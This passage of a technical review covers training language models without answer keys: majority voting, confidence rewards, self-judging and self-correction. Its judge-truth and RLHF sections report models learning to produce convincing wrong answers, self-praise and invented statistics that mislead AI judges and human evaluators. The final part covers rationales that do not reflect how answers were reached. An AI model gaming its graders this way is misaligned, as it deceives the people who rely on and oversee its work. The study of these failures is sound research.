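If the most probable answer is right, U equals V, and the label is wrong only through bad luck in sampling. If the most probable answer is wrong, U equals 1 − V, and only luck can make the label right. More rollouts reduce the luck in both cases. With ρ as the chance that a single rollout is right,

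V ≤ exp(−2*m*(ρ − ½)²).

This bound gives the following chances of a wrong label:

| Rollouts | If 60% are right | If 40% are right |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | At most 73% | At least 27% |
| 64 | At most 28% | At least 72% |
| 256 | At most 0.6% | At least 99.4% |

The bound is loose. A direct calculation for 64 rollouts, of which 40% are right on average, gives about a 95% chance of a wrong label.

As more answers are sampled per question, the error rate approaches the share of questions on which the policy's most probable answer is wrong. More sampling doesn't reduce that share, and there is no way to identify those questions from the votes, because a wrong answer can win by as large a majority as a right one. When a question has many possible answers, the right one can win with far less than half the votes, but it still loses if a single wrong answer is more common.

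Wang and colleagues observed the loop when they applied majority-vote training to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2025, where the original model was right in only 0.8% of attempts. Almost all the pseudo-labels were wrong throughout training, yet the share of rollouts that agreed with the majority climbed towards 100% while accuracy fell to zero.

#### Weak majorities and large updates

A vote can also produce a label that hardly any rollouts support. If a fraction *f* of the group agrees with the majority answer, each of those rollouts has an advantage of

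√((1 − *f*)/*f*).

Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, point out that this is largest when the consensus is weakest.

| Share agreeing (*f*) | Advantage of each agreeing rollout | *f* × advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

A rollout in a 20% majority gets four times the push of one in an 80% majority, although its answer is less likely to be right. But the total push towards the majority answer, calculated here in the last column, is the same at 20% as at 80%. When the majority is small, that push is concentrated in fewer rollouts, so the quirks of a few possibly mistaken rationales have a large effect.

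### Collapse to a single answer

The policy can go further and give the same answer to every question, rather than a separate wrong answer to each. Shafayat and colleagues note that this is an optimal policy under majority voting, because its rollouts always agree.

In the DAPO experiment, accuracy peaked after about 400–600 steps and then collapsed. At that point, the reward jumped and the policy moved sharply away from the original model. The policy ended up writing essentially random text followed by a stock answer that hardly depended on the question. Training on the easier MATH problems led to a similar collapse, but only after more than two passes through the data.

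Ye and colleagues measured such a collapse in Qwen3-1.7B-Base, trained on 7,500 MATH problems with eight rollouts each. The model converged on the answer "1". Its training reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996, close to the apparent maximum of 2 (one point for agreement and one for format). Meanwhile, its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. The correct answer is 1 for about 2.4% of the training problems, so the model was right only when the answer was 1.

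The written reasoning can stay correct even after the final answer has become wrong. In one example, the model was asked for the sum of the two values of *x* at which 3*x*² + 5*x* + 2 is zero. It correctly found −2/3 and −1 and added them to get −5/3, but then gave 1 as its final answer. Training mostly changed the answer tokens, while the reasoning tokens moved away from the original model much more slowly.

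Ye and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of how a policy chooses its final answer. The score of answer *k* on question *x* is

ℓ_*k*(*x*) = **w**_*k* · **h**(*x*) + b_*k*,

where **h**(*x*) depends on the question, but **w**_*k* and b_*k* are the same for all questions. When *k* wins a vote, the update raises b_*k*, which makes *k* more likely on every other question too. It then wins more votes. The usual penalty for moving away from the original model does little to prevent this. It adds up over tokens, so changing a one-token answer costs much less than changing a long rationale. Once every rollout gives the same answer, all the advantages are zero and training can't undo the collapse.

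A stronger starting model delays the problem but doesn't remove it. Qwen3-14B-Base improved from 76.3% to 79.8% on the validation problems, then fell to 75.1%.

The number of training questions also matters. When Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on just the 30 problems of AIME 2024, it soon gave the same answer to each problem on nearly every attempt, and its accuracy stayed high. They suggest that learning stopped once the votes were unanimous, before the model found one answer to give to every problem, whereas a large training set keeps supplying questions that the model answers inconsistently. A small set does not always prevent collapse, however, since Wang and colleagues' weaker model collapsed on AIME 2025, which also has only 30 problems.

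### Rewarding confidence

A related family of methods does without votes and rewards the policy for being confident. (Models can also grade their answers in words, which the next section covers.) One common measure, *self-certainty*, compares the model's prediction of each token with a uniform guess over its vocabulary V:

*c* = −(1/|V|) Σᵥ log(|V| *p*(*v*)),

where *p*(*v*) is the probability of token *v*. The value is 0 if all tokens are equally likely and grows as the model rules more of them out. The reward is the average over the response, and nothing in it depends on whether the answer is right.

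Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, compared self-certainty with two rewards based on entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's predictions are. They showed that, under simplifying assumptions, all three reduce the model's entropy. In their experiments, accuracy generally rose for about the first 20 steps and then declined, sometimes to below its starting level. Some runs broke down completely, with a sudden drop in response length.

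The early improvement came mostly from following instructions better, with only a small gain in reasoning. This fits the paper's finding that models already trained to follow instructions gained little. As training continued, words such as "but" and "wait" became less frequent, much as they did under self-distillation. Qwen2.5-Math was an exception and kept improving, which is another reason not to generalise from that family of models.

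More recently, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, trained three models to maximise average self-certainty, a measure of confidence. All three improved at first and then got worse. For Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, self-certainty kept rising while accuracy on MATH validation problems fell to zero.

Lu and colleagues then based the reward on only some of the tokens in each response. Rewarding confidence in the most certain tenth of tokens produced fast gains followed by a steep decline. Rewarding it in the least certain tenth preserved more of the improvement, and accuracy ended at about 60%. Their method rewards a response only if it is more confident than most of the other responses at several levels of certainty. It raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average accuracy on 12 benchmarks from 24.0% to 39.2% by the end of training. The best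 checkpoint trained on average self-certainty scored 34.5%.

A model rewarded for confidence on open-ended tasks can score well by writing almost nothing. Ye and colleagues rewarded a model for low-entropy answers to writing tasks, and it soon replied to nearly every request with three dots.

### Stopping early and fixing the labels

The simplest remedy is to stop training before accuracy collapses. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, with its known answers, and monitored accuracy on those problems. Accuracy peaked at almost the same step on all their test sets, so even this small sample identified a good stopping point. But a high average can hide questions on which accuracy has already fallen. Stopping early would not help in the example with −13, where accuracy falls from the first round.

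Another option is to set the answer key by majority vote before training starts and never update it. This breaks the loop, because errors that spread during training can no longer change the key. Shafayat and colleagues found that fixed labels made training much more stable and produced accuracy comparable to updated labels, so updating the labels seems to have added risk without much benefit. However, the mistakes in the original key remain, and training still rewards them.

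Training on only the easiest third of DAPO, where the majority answer is more likely to be right, greatly delayed the collapse, and accuracy reached a level comparable to training on the full set with the real answers. Choosing the questions by how consistently the original model answered them worked and required no known answers.

### Abstaining when the consensus is weak

Yan and colleagues' method accepts the majority answer as correct only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. Otherwise, no answer counts as correct. The method also penalises answers that have less than 12.5% of the votes and come from rollouts with above-average uncertainty. The idea is that it is easier to recognise that a rare, uncertain answer is wrong than to recognise that any answer is right.

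With Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 32 votes per question, the full method reached 26.9% accuracy on AIME 2025, compared with 16.8% for plain voting. With 64 votes, the scores were closer, at 22.8% and 19.0%. Both parts of the method contributed to the accuracy of the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, which scored 8.4% on AIME 2025 with the full method, 3.9% when the method always accepted the majority answer, and 1.2% when it never penalised rare answers.

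Abstention can also leave a model with too little to learn from. On the Minerva problems, Qwen2.5-3B scored 29.5% with this method and 31.6% with plain voting. Yan and colleagues suggest that correct answers differed in rounding or notation, which split the vote and made the method abstain too often.

The thresholds don't filter out a wrong answer that gets enough votes. In the example with −13, the wrong answer has 60% of the votes and a 20-point lead, so it meets both thresholds and is rewarded.

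### Masking the answer tokens

Ye and colleagues still use votes to calculate the reward, but leave the tokens of the final answer out of the update. Training can then make a rationale more or less likely but can't directly raise the probability of writing "1" at the end. The reward for each rollout is also the share of votes that its answer received, instead of all or nothing.

The policy also reads pairs of its own solutions and gives a short answer after each pair, without writing out new reasoning. Counting these answers as extra votes made the winning answer right more often. On average, the method scored slightly better than sampling 64 full rollouts and took less than a third of the time.

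The table gives average accuracy on nine benchmarks. For majority voting, it uses the best checkpoint before any collapse.

| Model | Before training | Majority voting | Masking method | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 24.0% | 32.6% | 35.2% | 35.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 28.0% | 30.9% | 31.2% | 31.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5% | 41.4% | 43.3% | 43.9% |

The improvement over the best voting checkpoint is modest, and the larger benefit is that training remained stable for ten passes through the data. Removing the mask brought the collapse back. With partial masking, training was stable when answer tokens received a quarter of the normal update, but accuracy declined gradually at half and collapsed quickly at three quarters.

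The rationales also seem to have improved. On AIME 2025, the reasoning supported the final answer in 80% of cases after training with the mask, compared with 50% after plain voting.

Masking prevents one answer from spreading to every question, but training can still reinforce flawed reasoning when the majority answer is wrong. If −13 wins the vote, training reinforces the rationale "Taking 5 from −8 gives −13", even though it leaves the final number out of the update. Ye and colleagues' claim that masking forces the policy to improve by reasoning better is therefore too strong.

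### Checking votes with tools

Correcting a popular mistake requires evidence from outside the vote. Liao and colleagues propose having a second language model turn each rollout's reasoning into a short Python program and run it. If the program's output matches the rollout's answer, that rollout's vote counts five times.

Giving extra votes to rollouts that pass a check can overturn a wrong majority, even if the check is unreliable. Suppose that 40 of 100 rollouts end in the right answer, −3, and 60 end in −13. The check passes half of the right rollouts and a tenth of the wrong ones, and each rollout that passes gets five votes instead of one. The right answer then has 20 × 5 + 20 = 120 votes, and the wrong one has 6 × 5 + 54 = 84.

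With the check, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 20.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 15.8% under plain TTRL. The gain on MATH-500 was smaller, from 73.0% to 74.6%, because a majority vote is more often right on easier problems. The method did better than plain TTRL in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark.

Some of the improvement may come from using a second model, although that model could solve only 1.7% of the AIME problems by itself. When Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B wrote its own checking programs, accuracy was 16.7%, less than one percentage point above plain TTRL. But Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B kept nearly all the gain when they checked their own work.

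Checking the votes with a logic solver helped most clearly on puzzles about two characters, each of whom either always lies or always tells the truth. Plain TTRL lowered a small Qwen model's accuracy on these puzzles from 52.1% to 48.6%, while TTRL with the solver check raised it to 78.5%.

The interpreter runs the code exactly, but the checking model can make mistakes when it translates a rationale into code. Its verdicts on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's rollouts were right only 73.2% of the time, and code that copies a mistaken assumption from the rationale may confirm the wrong answer. Discarding every rollout that failed the check therefore worked less well than giving extra weight to those that passed. With an even weaker checking model of 0.5 billion parameters, the pseudo-labels became less stable than those from a plain majority vote.

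## Models that judge and correct their own work

Majority voting needs short answers that a program can compare. A model can instead read its own answers and grade them, which also works for essays, advice and other text where no two answers match exactly. But without an answer key, the model may reward answers that look right even when they are wrong, and training then makes such answers more likely.

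### Self-rewarding training

The idea has roots in Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues introduced in 2022. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, compares the method to the filter in STaR, with safety principles in place of the answer key, and warns that a model's biases may grow when it both writes and judges the answers.

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used one model both to write responses and to grade them. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of grading responses. Each round of self-rewarding then had four steps.

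1. A separate, fixed model wrote new prompts.
2. The model in training wrote four responses to each prompt.
3. The same model scored each response out of 5, three times over, and the researchers took the average.
4. The best and worst responses to each prompt formed a pair. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a training method that works on such pairs, made the better-scoring response more likely relative to the other.

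After two rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on a set of general instructions rose from 9.9% to 20.4%, as judged by GPT-4. Mathematics and logical reasoning did not improve. The scoring instructions may be part of the reason, since they award points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise but never mention correctness. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also reports that such methods do poorly in mathematics, and has the model judge individual steps instead.

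Self-judging can work when an answer is much easier to check than to find. Simonds and Lopez (*Self Rewarding Self Improving*, 2025) trained models this way on Countdown puzzles and on problems from a university integration contest. Anyone can check a Countdown solution by doing the arithmetic, and an integral by differentiating it. When Qwen 2.5 7B also wrote its own practice problems, it improved by 8% and overtook GPT-4o on integration.

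### The judge-truth gap

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Chenyu Zhou (2026) measured what happens when the judge is less reliable. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 grade-school math problems from GSM8K, then judged each answer without seeing the correct one. Zhou used DPO to train the model to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected, and ran this process for two rounds. The model's accuracy stayed low because it had to reply in a fixed format with extended reasoning switched off.

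Zhou also compared every final answer with the dataset's answer key, but did not use the results in training or show them to the judge. Averaged over three runs on the 1,319 test problems, these results differed greatly from the judge's verdicts.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge accepted | 71.6% | 93.8% |
| Answers that were right | 20.9% | 20.2% |

The difference between the two rows is the *judge-truth gap*. It was about 51 percentage points before training, so the judge was already far too generous, and training widened the gap to 73.5 points.

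The policy learned to make mistakes that even the original, untrained model accepted more often. Because the same model wrote and judged the answers, Zhou used the original model as the judge to rule out the possibility that the trained judge had simply become more lenient. On a sample of 128 problems, the original model accepted 65% of the wrong answers written before training and 89% of those written afterwards, although the number of wrong answers had barely changed.

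The wrong answers that the judge accepted after training were shorter on average than those it had accepted before, and they were neatly laid out but had faulty arithmetic. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains models to simulate the environments that AI agents work in, reports a cruder trick, in which a policy can raise its score by adding phrases that praise its own output. Part of the reward in that work comes from a rule-based check that such phrases can't influence.

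In a control experiment, Zhou rewarded answers for matching the answer key and changed nothing else. The judge's pass rate stayed in line with accuracy, so the inflation came from rewarding the judge's approval. Accuracy rose by only three points even with this perfect reward, so there was little to gain in such a short run. The flat accuracy under self-judging is therefore weak evidence that the judge prevented learning.

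### Why the gap shrinks when accuracy is high

Let A be the policy's accuracy, FPR the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and FNR the share of right answers that it rejects. The judge's pass rate is

pass rate = A(1 − FNR) + (1 − A)FPR.

Subtracting A gives

gap = (1 − A)FPR − A × FNR.

The gap widens when the judge accepts wrong answers and narrows when it rejects right ones. In the run for which Zhou reports both error rates, FPR rose from 0.651 to 0.906, while FNR stayed at about 0.035. With A at 0.20, the formula gives a final gap of 0.80 × 0.906 − 0.20 × 0.035, or about 0.72.

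The judge's false positive rate can't exceed 1, so the gap can't exceed 1 − A, where A is the policy's accuracy. If a policy is right 90% of the time, the gap is at most ten percentage points, even if its judge accepts every answer. Zhou's results in four settings follow this pattern.

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
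|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning suppressed | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning suppressed | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points | 93.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, written reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, factual questions | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points | Not reported |

A poor judge can still produce a small gap. With written reasoning, the gap was under nine points mainly because few wrong answers were left, and the judge still accepted more than half of them. When a mostly accurate policy gets a question wrong, self-judging can therefore keep rewarding the mistake while the overall figures look good.

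The judge also became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, with Youden's J dropping from 0.31 to 0.06. The policy had learned to cause the judge's errors, much as the models in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments learned to use trigger words.

### Why a panel of judges doesn't help much

Zhou showed the same answers to judges from other model families, none of which had taken part in the training. These judges also accepted more of the wrong answers written after training.

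| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own judge) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

The last row shows the run with the smallest effect of the three. Across all three runs, the unanimous panel accepted an average of 65% of the wrong answers after training.

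A panel of judges that must agree unanimously will accept many more wrong answers if its members all find the same answers plausible. Suppose that half of a policy's wrong answers look plausible, and that each of three judges accepts 80% of those and 20% of the rest. Each judge then accepts half of the wrong answers. If their mistakes were unrelated, all three would accept the same wrong answer 12.5% of the time. But because plausible answers tend to fool all of them, they do so (0.8³ + 0.2³)/2, or 26%, of the time. If training then makes every wrong answer plausible, this rises to 51%.

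Training with the panel's verdict as the reward increased the share of wrong answers accepted by all three judges from 41% to 73%. The policy had learned to satisfy all three at once, and this carried over to a fourth judge outside the panel, Qwen3-14B, which accepted 85% of wrong answers, up from 56%.

### Making the judge commit to an answer first

When the judge was told to solve the problem itself and to reject answers when uncertain, it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. That share fell to 1.2%, about one answer in the sample of 128 problems, when the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, and accept only a match. The judge could see the policy's answer both times. Zhou concludes that the judge had been anchoring on that answer, meaning that seeing it pulled the judge's own working towards it.

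The rule works because a judge that reaches its answer independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself. Its FPR therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those problems, which was about 7% here. An FPR of 71.9% is far above that limit, so the judge can't have been working independently, whatever its instructions were.

Hiding the policy's answer until the judge had solved the problem worked equally well. On the full test set, the judge then accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of right ones. When Zhou used this judge for the training reward, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs. The policy's accuracy stayed flat, so the change prevented inflation but did not make the policy better at mathematics.

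Like majority voting, this method replaces the answer key with a pseudo-label, in this case the judge's own answer, so it too can reward wrong answers. If the policy and the judge both work out (−8) − (−5) as −13, the judge will find that the answers match and reward the mistake.

### How far the result reaches

Zhou's main experiment is an unusually favourable test for this remedy. The policy was right about 20% of the time because it couldn't reason at length, whereas the same model solved 93% of the problems when acting as an independent judge. In practice, a policy's accuracy is more likely to be low because the problems are hard for it, and they would also be hard for a judge of similar ability.

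Zhou's programming experiments are closer to that situation. Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning normally, wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent problems, and about 27% of the programs passed hidden tests. Zhou did not train the model, but only selected programs that the model's own judge approved of. As the number of programs to choose from rose from one to 16, the judge-truth gap grew from 20 to 59 points, while the share of chosen programs that passed the tests rose only to 29%. The effect therefore does not require suppressed reasoning, though selection is a less severe test than training.

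Having the judge commit to its own answer first helped only when the judge was good enough at the task. This cut the gap from 38 to 23 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but widened it from 59 to 64 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, because most of that judge's own solutions were wrong. The gap also depended on the wording of the instructions. On the same programs, a Llama judge's gap was −11 points with strict instructions and +72 with lenient ones.

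The effect of training also varied between runs. When Gemma-3-12B was both policy and judge, the pass rate rose sharply in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two. The evidence is weaker for models that write out their reasoning. The gap on grade-school problems was only 9 to 13 points, and the 54% figure above comes from a single run on a harder variant of those problems.

### Wrong answers that persuade people

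Human judges can be misled in much the same way. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They are a different group from the Wen and colleagues who analysed outcome reward. RLHF usually trains a reward model to predict people's ratings, then trains the policy to get high scores from that model.

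In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs. The researchers trained the question-answering model with two different reward models. They rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with only two or three simple tests of their own. They then recruited 35 people to judge the arguments and 10 students to judge the programs.

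| Training reward | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs people accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading: ratings from a public chatbot site | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming: two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. An automatic stand-in for the human evaluators had supplied the training reward, so the models had learned to be convincing in ways that also worked on people, much as Zhou's wrong answers convinced new judges.

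Before training, the models' arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, the arguments were more consistent and used invented statistics or selected quotations that people found credible. Wrong programs became harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests more often. One such program fooled the evaluator even though it passed only 26.8% of the full test suite. The earlier model's attempt passed 58.3% of the suite but failed the evaluator's first test.

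The evaluators had only three minutes to judge an argument about a passage of some 5,000 tokens, which would take most people well over ten minutes to read. They therefore had to rely on the argument itself, like a judge that doesn't solve the problem first. People with more time might do better, though Wen and colleagues didn't test this. When the researchers trained models on actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often.

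### Asking a model to correct itself

A model that can judge its answers might also be able to fix them before giving them. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this on the models of the time in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They asked each model to answer a question, review its answer and answer again, without outside feedback.

| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
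|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| Llama 2 70B, GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

Earlier studies had reported large gains from self-correction, but they used the correct answer to decide when the model should stop revising. With this help, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonsenseQA. Random guessing could produce much of that gain. The questions have five options, so a model that tried two of the other four at random whenever its first answer was wrong would reach about 88%.

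A simple formula shows why unaided review often lowers accuracy. If a model's first answer is right with probability A, and a review fixes a wrong answer with probability *r* and spoils a right one with probability *k*, accuracy changes by

(1 − A)*r* − A*k*.

At GPT-4's starting accuracy of 95.5%, *r* has to be 21 times as large as *k* to keep accuracy from falling. A model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones is unlikely to achieve this.

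More recent models are better at correcting their own work. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) found that models did better when they reviewed their answers than with ordinary prompting, in tests of following constraints, complex reasoning and word games. The gains were most consistent where answers were easy to verify. Some stronger models gained little, and some weaker ones could not revise their answers well.

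### Errors that models correct only in other people's work

When a model fails to correct a mistake, it may not know enough to spot it, or it may simply carry on without checking. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these cases by inserting the same mistake in two places. In one version, the mistake appeared in the user's message, and in the other, in the model's own unfinished reply. The measure, called the *self-correction blind spot*, is

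1 − (accuracy after its own mistake / accuracy after the user's mistake).

If a model corrects 60% of the user's mistakes but only 21% of the same mistakes in its own reply, its blind spot is 65%, because its correction rate is 65% lower for its own mistakes. The average blind spot across 14 models without extended reasoning was 64.5%. This doesn't mean that the models failed to correct 64.5% of their errors.

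Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-14B reached the right answer in 11.7% of cases without "Wait" and 86.8% with it, slightly more than the 84.3% it reached with reasoning on. The models were evidently able to fix most of these mistakes. However, every example in the benchmark contains a mistake, so the benchmark measures something like *r* but not *k*, the risk that "Wait" will make a model abandon a right answer.

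The inserted mistakes were also often ones the model wouldn't have made. Tsui took mistakes that models had made naturally and failed to correct, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to recognise the rest, and a prompt to look again may not help with those.

### Training models to correct themselves

Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In common datasets for fine-tuning models to follow instructions, the typical example has no words such as "wait" or "hold on", because people write and prefer polished answers. In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the typical example has 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 examples from one of these datasets cut its blind spot by 76%, even though the tests were about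 mathematics and almost none of the examples were. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that training on confident solutions, free of doubts and corrections, made a reasoning model worse.

Adding artificial mistakes to the training data is less successful. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* reports that training models to notice and correct errors inserted into rationales brought no significant improvement, even on simple tasks. Models that noticed their own error often repeated it. The inserted errors differed from the ones the models made themselves, so practice on inserted errors didn't carry over well to the models' own. Tsui measured the benefit of fine-tuning on inserted errors, so it is unclear how much it helps with natural ones.

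Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch because the policy practises on its own current mistakes. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) credits reinforcement learning, rather than fine-tuning on examples, with making self-correction usable. Kumar and colleagues introduced an influential early method, SCoRe, in 2024. As *DRIFT* (2026) describes it, the policy attempts each question twice, and training encourages it to turn a wrong first attempt into a right second one while a penalty keeps it close to the original model.

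*MM-ReCoder* (2026) applies a similar method to writing code that reproduces a chart. The first stage of training samples many revisions of a single first attempt, so that the reward reflects how good each revision is. The second stage trains the first attempt and the revision together, and using the two stages in sequence worked better than using either alone. First attempts also improved during training, which matters because a policy rewarded only for improving on its first attempt could score well by making that attempt worse.

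Some of these methods teach a narrower skill than self-correction. In *Learning to Correct* (2026), the policy gets several attempts, with feedback from an external checker after each one on whether it was right. The comparisons in *DRIFT* likewise show the model when its first answer is wrong. Both train a model to revise an answer already identified as wrong, but Huang and colleagues' results suggest that detecting the mistake is harder. *CoVerRL* (2026) tries to train checking and correcting together without answer labels, and notes that few studies have attempted this. Without labels, however, a model's mistaken check can again become part of the training signal.

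### Whether models go easier on their own work

Many studies report that models used as judges prefer their own answers, but a model may prefer its own answer because that answer is better, or pick it by chance when it can't tell which is better. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for both. They took questions on which a judge's own answer was the worse of two and replaced that answer with an equally wrong one from another model. If the judge favoured the replacement just as often, authorship couldn't be the reason it had favoured its own answer.

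On one reading test, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers a 33.5% chance of winning on average, but it gave other models' wrong answers a chance 7.6 points higher. This suggests that the model was uncertain rather than biased towards its own answers. Across the experiments that Roytburg and colleagues reproduced, such uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. Some real bias remained. Gemma-2-9b, for example, still favoured its own worse answers by 22.9 points on a set of general instructions.

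Other studies also find that models' preference for their own answers remains after controls. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared judges' rankings of medical answers with a panel of outside models' rankings of the same answers, and found that the judges still favoured their own. *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that, on questions about medical images, models were more inclined to accept their own answers than other models' answers, and that this tendency was stronger on average when the answers were wrong. This is more worrying for self-rewarding training because it selectively rewards a model's own mistakes.

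Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AudioProcessBench*, asked six models to find the faulty steps in their own rationales about sound recordings and in those of the other five. Four models did worse on their own rationales and two did better. The deficit was largest for Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Step-Audio-R1, the two best open-weight critics. Stronger models may make subtler errors that are harder for any critic to find, which could explain part of the deficit.

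By contrast, *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed verdicts almost equally well whether it was told they were its own or another model's. Accuracy after the review differed by at most 0.8 points across seven kinds of bias. But Claude had written the verdicts in both cases. The experiment therefore shows that Claude didn't defend a verdict because it was labeled as its own, but leaves open whether Claude misses errors in its verdicts for the same reasons it made them.

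These results are compatible if shared ways of reasoning matter more than knowing who wrote the text. In the medical study, revealing which model had written each answer weakened the preference by only about 8%. However, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that authorship labels can shift verdicts in both directions.

Even without favouritism, reviewing a verdict has limits. Yin and colleagues added invented citations to wrong answers, and Claude chose the wrong answer in 106 of 500 cases. Asking it to review its verdicts for this bias corrected 28 of these errors. Claude often recognised that the citation was fake but still declared the verdict unbiased. A warning about such citations before it judged corrected 62. Like committing to an answer first, the warning came before the judge had settled on a view.

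A different model must be good at the task to be a better reviewer than the original model. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and documentation that Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written. A fresh session of Opus did about as well at finding them as GPT-5.4, with no significant difference, and a cheaper model from another developer did no better than either. Opus and GPT-5.4 found partly different errors. One review from each found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Opus. However, the mixed pair did not find significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from combining different models.

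## Reasoning written to justify a conclusion already reached

A model can settle on an answer early and then write steps that lead to it. The answer would have been the same with better or worse steps, or none, but people and models that judge the rationale tend to assume that it produced the answer. STaR's rationalization produces this kind of reasoning on purpose by giving the model the answer first. Models also produce it without being shown the answer, and rewarding the final answer does little to prevent this.

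### Why outcome reward allows it

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) describes two paths that information can take from the question to a model's final answer, one through the rationale and the other a shortcut that bypasses it. An update that makes a right answer more likely can strengthen either path, and the reward is the same for both.

The earlier formula for expected advantage suggests what happens to the rationale when a model relies on the shortcut. Let *h*(*r*) be the chance of a right answer after the model has written rationale *r*. The expected advantage of that rationale is

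(*h*(*r*) − μ)/σ,

where μ is the mean reward and σ the standard deviation. Suppose the model is right 60% of the time whatever it writes. Then *h*(*r*) is 0.6 for every rationale, μ is also 0.6, and a careful derivation and a meaningless sentence both have an expected advantage of zero. Individual rollouts still get pushed up or down, but the pushes have nothing to do with what the rationale says. The text is free to drift away from whatever produced the answer.

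If rationales do help, *h*(*r*) varies between them and training favours the useful ones. How much a rationale matters depends on the model and the task, and researchers were testing this before RLVR became common.

### Early tests

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples that favoured a particular answer. The models' answers followed this bias, but their rationales gave other reasons and didn't mention it, according to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023).

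Lanham and colleagues looked for the same problem without planting a bias. They took rationales that a 175-billion-parameter model had written for eight sets of multiple-choice questions and changed them in four ways: cutting them off after each sentence, inserting a mistake and letting the model continue from there, replacing all the text with dots, and having another model reword it. In one example, the answer clearly depended on the rationale. The question was what share of a population owns at least four televisions if 30% own a television and 24% of those own four or more. The model had correctly calculated 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the rationale, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%.

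On other questions it hardly did. The researchers cut the rationale short at different points, and the last column below shows how often, on average, the model's answer then differed from its answer after the full text.

| Task | Accuracy without rationale | Accuracy with rationale | Effect of cutting the rationale short |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 |
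| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 |

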